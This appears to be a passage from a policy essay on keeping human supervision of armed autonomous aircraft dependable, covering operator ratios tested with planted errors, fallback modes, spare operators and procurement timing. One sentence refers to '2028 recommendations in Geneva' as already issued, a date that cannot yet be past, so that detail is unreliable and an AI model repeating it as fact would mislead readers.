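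A force could also set the number of aircraft per operator by how well crews supervise them in tests. It might start at two and allow three only after crews supervising three had caught at least 87 of 100 planted errors and vetoed no more than 5% of correct attacks. Catching 87 of 100 gives 95% confidence that the true catch rate is above 80%. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, testing for each increase takes about 500 hours of reviewing, and a major software update could mean starting again. No armed force appears to have announced such a rule for a weapon, but airlines do something similar when they retest pilots in simulators. Crews might learn to spot the planted errors and little else, so testers would have to keep inventing new ones.

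Fallback modes let commanders use an aircraft whose software is not ready. A wingman without permission to shoot can still carry sensors ahead of the fighters or act as a decoy. When operators fall behind, armed drones can circle and hold their fire, as Ukraine's Pasika drones do until someone identifies a target. But circling gives the enemy longer to shoot at the drones. Extra modes can also confuse crews, as the standby setting on the Patriot launchers may have done before the second shootdown of 2003. A force should therefore have few such modes and practise them often.

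Spare operators cost more, but they are the most direct protection against an optimistic ratio. In the example with 100 aircraft, the force would train 150 extra people, who would cost $22.5 million a year at a hypothetical $150,000 each. If one person really can supervise five aircraft, the extra people can review targets or shorten everyone's shifts. If the true number is two, the force can fly all 100 aircraft with proper supervision instead of 40. Budget officials will object, because needing fewer people was one of the reasons for buying the aircraft. The Air Force's shortage of drone crews in 2015 shows what happens without spare people, but no force appears to have published a plan to train more operators than its intended ratio requires.

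A date range helps only if planners tie decisions to it. If supervision of wingmen could become dependable at any time from 2031 to 2037, a force can start training operators now, since it will need them whatever the date and training takes years. It can buy 30 aircraft for trials and exercises, and order the other 70 when crews have passed. But smaller batches raise the price of each aircraft, and a supplier may leave the business if the second order takes too long. Planning for a range also leaves room to adapt to any rules that follow the 2028 recommendations in Geneva.

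Since 2003, the British Treasury has told planners of public projects to add an allowance for optimism, based on how far earlier projects overran. Weapons planners could add a similar allowance to the date a weapon will first be fielded, but not to the date its supervision will become dependable, because there is no public record of dependable supervision yet to base one on. For a drone that searches for targets among civilians, the plan should leave that second date blank and give the unit another weapon in the meantime.
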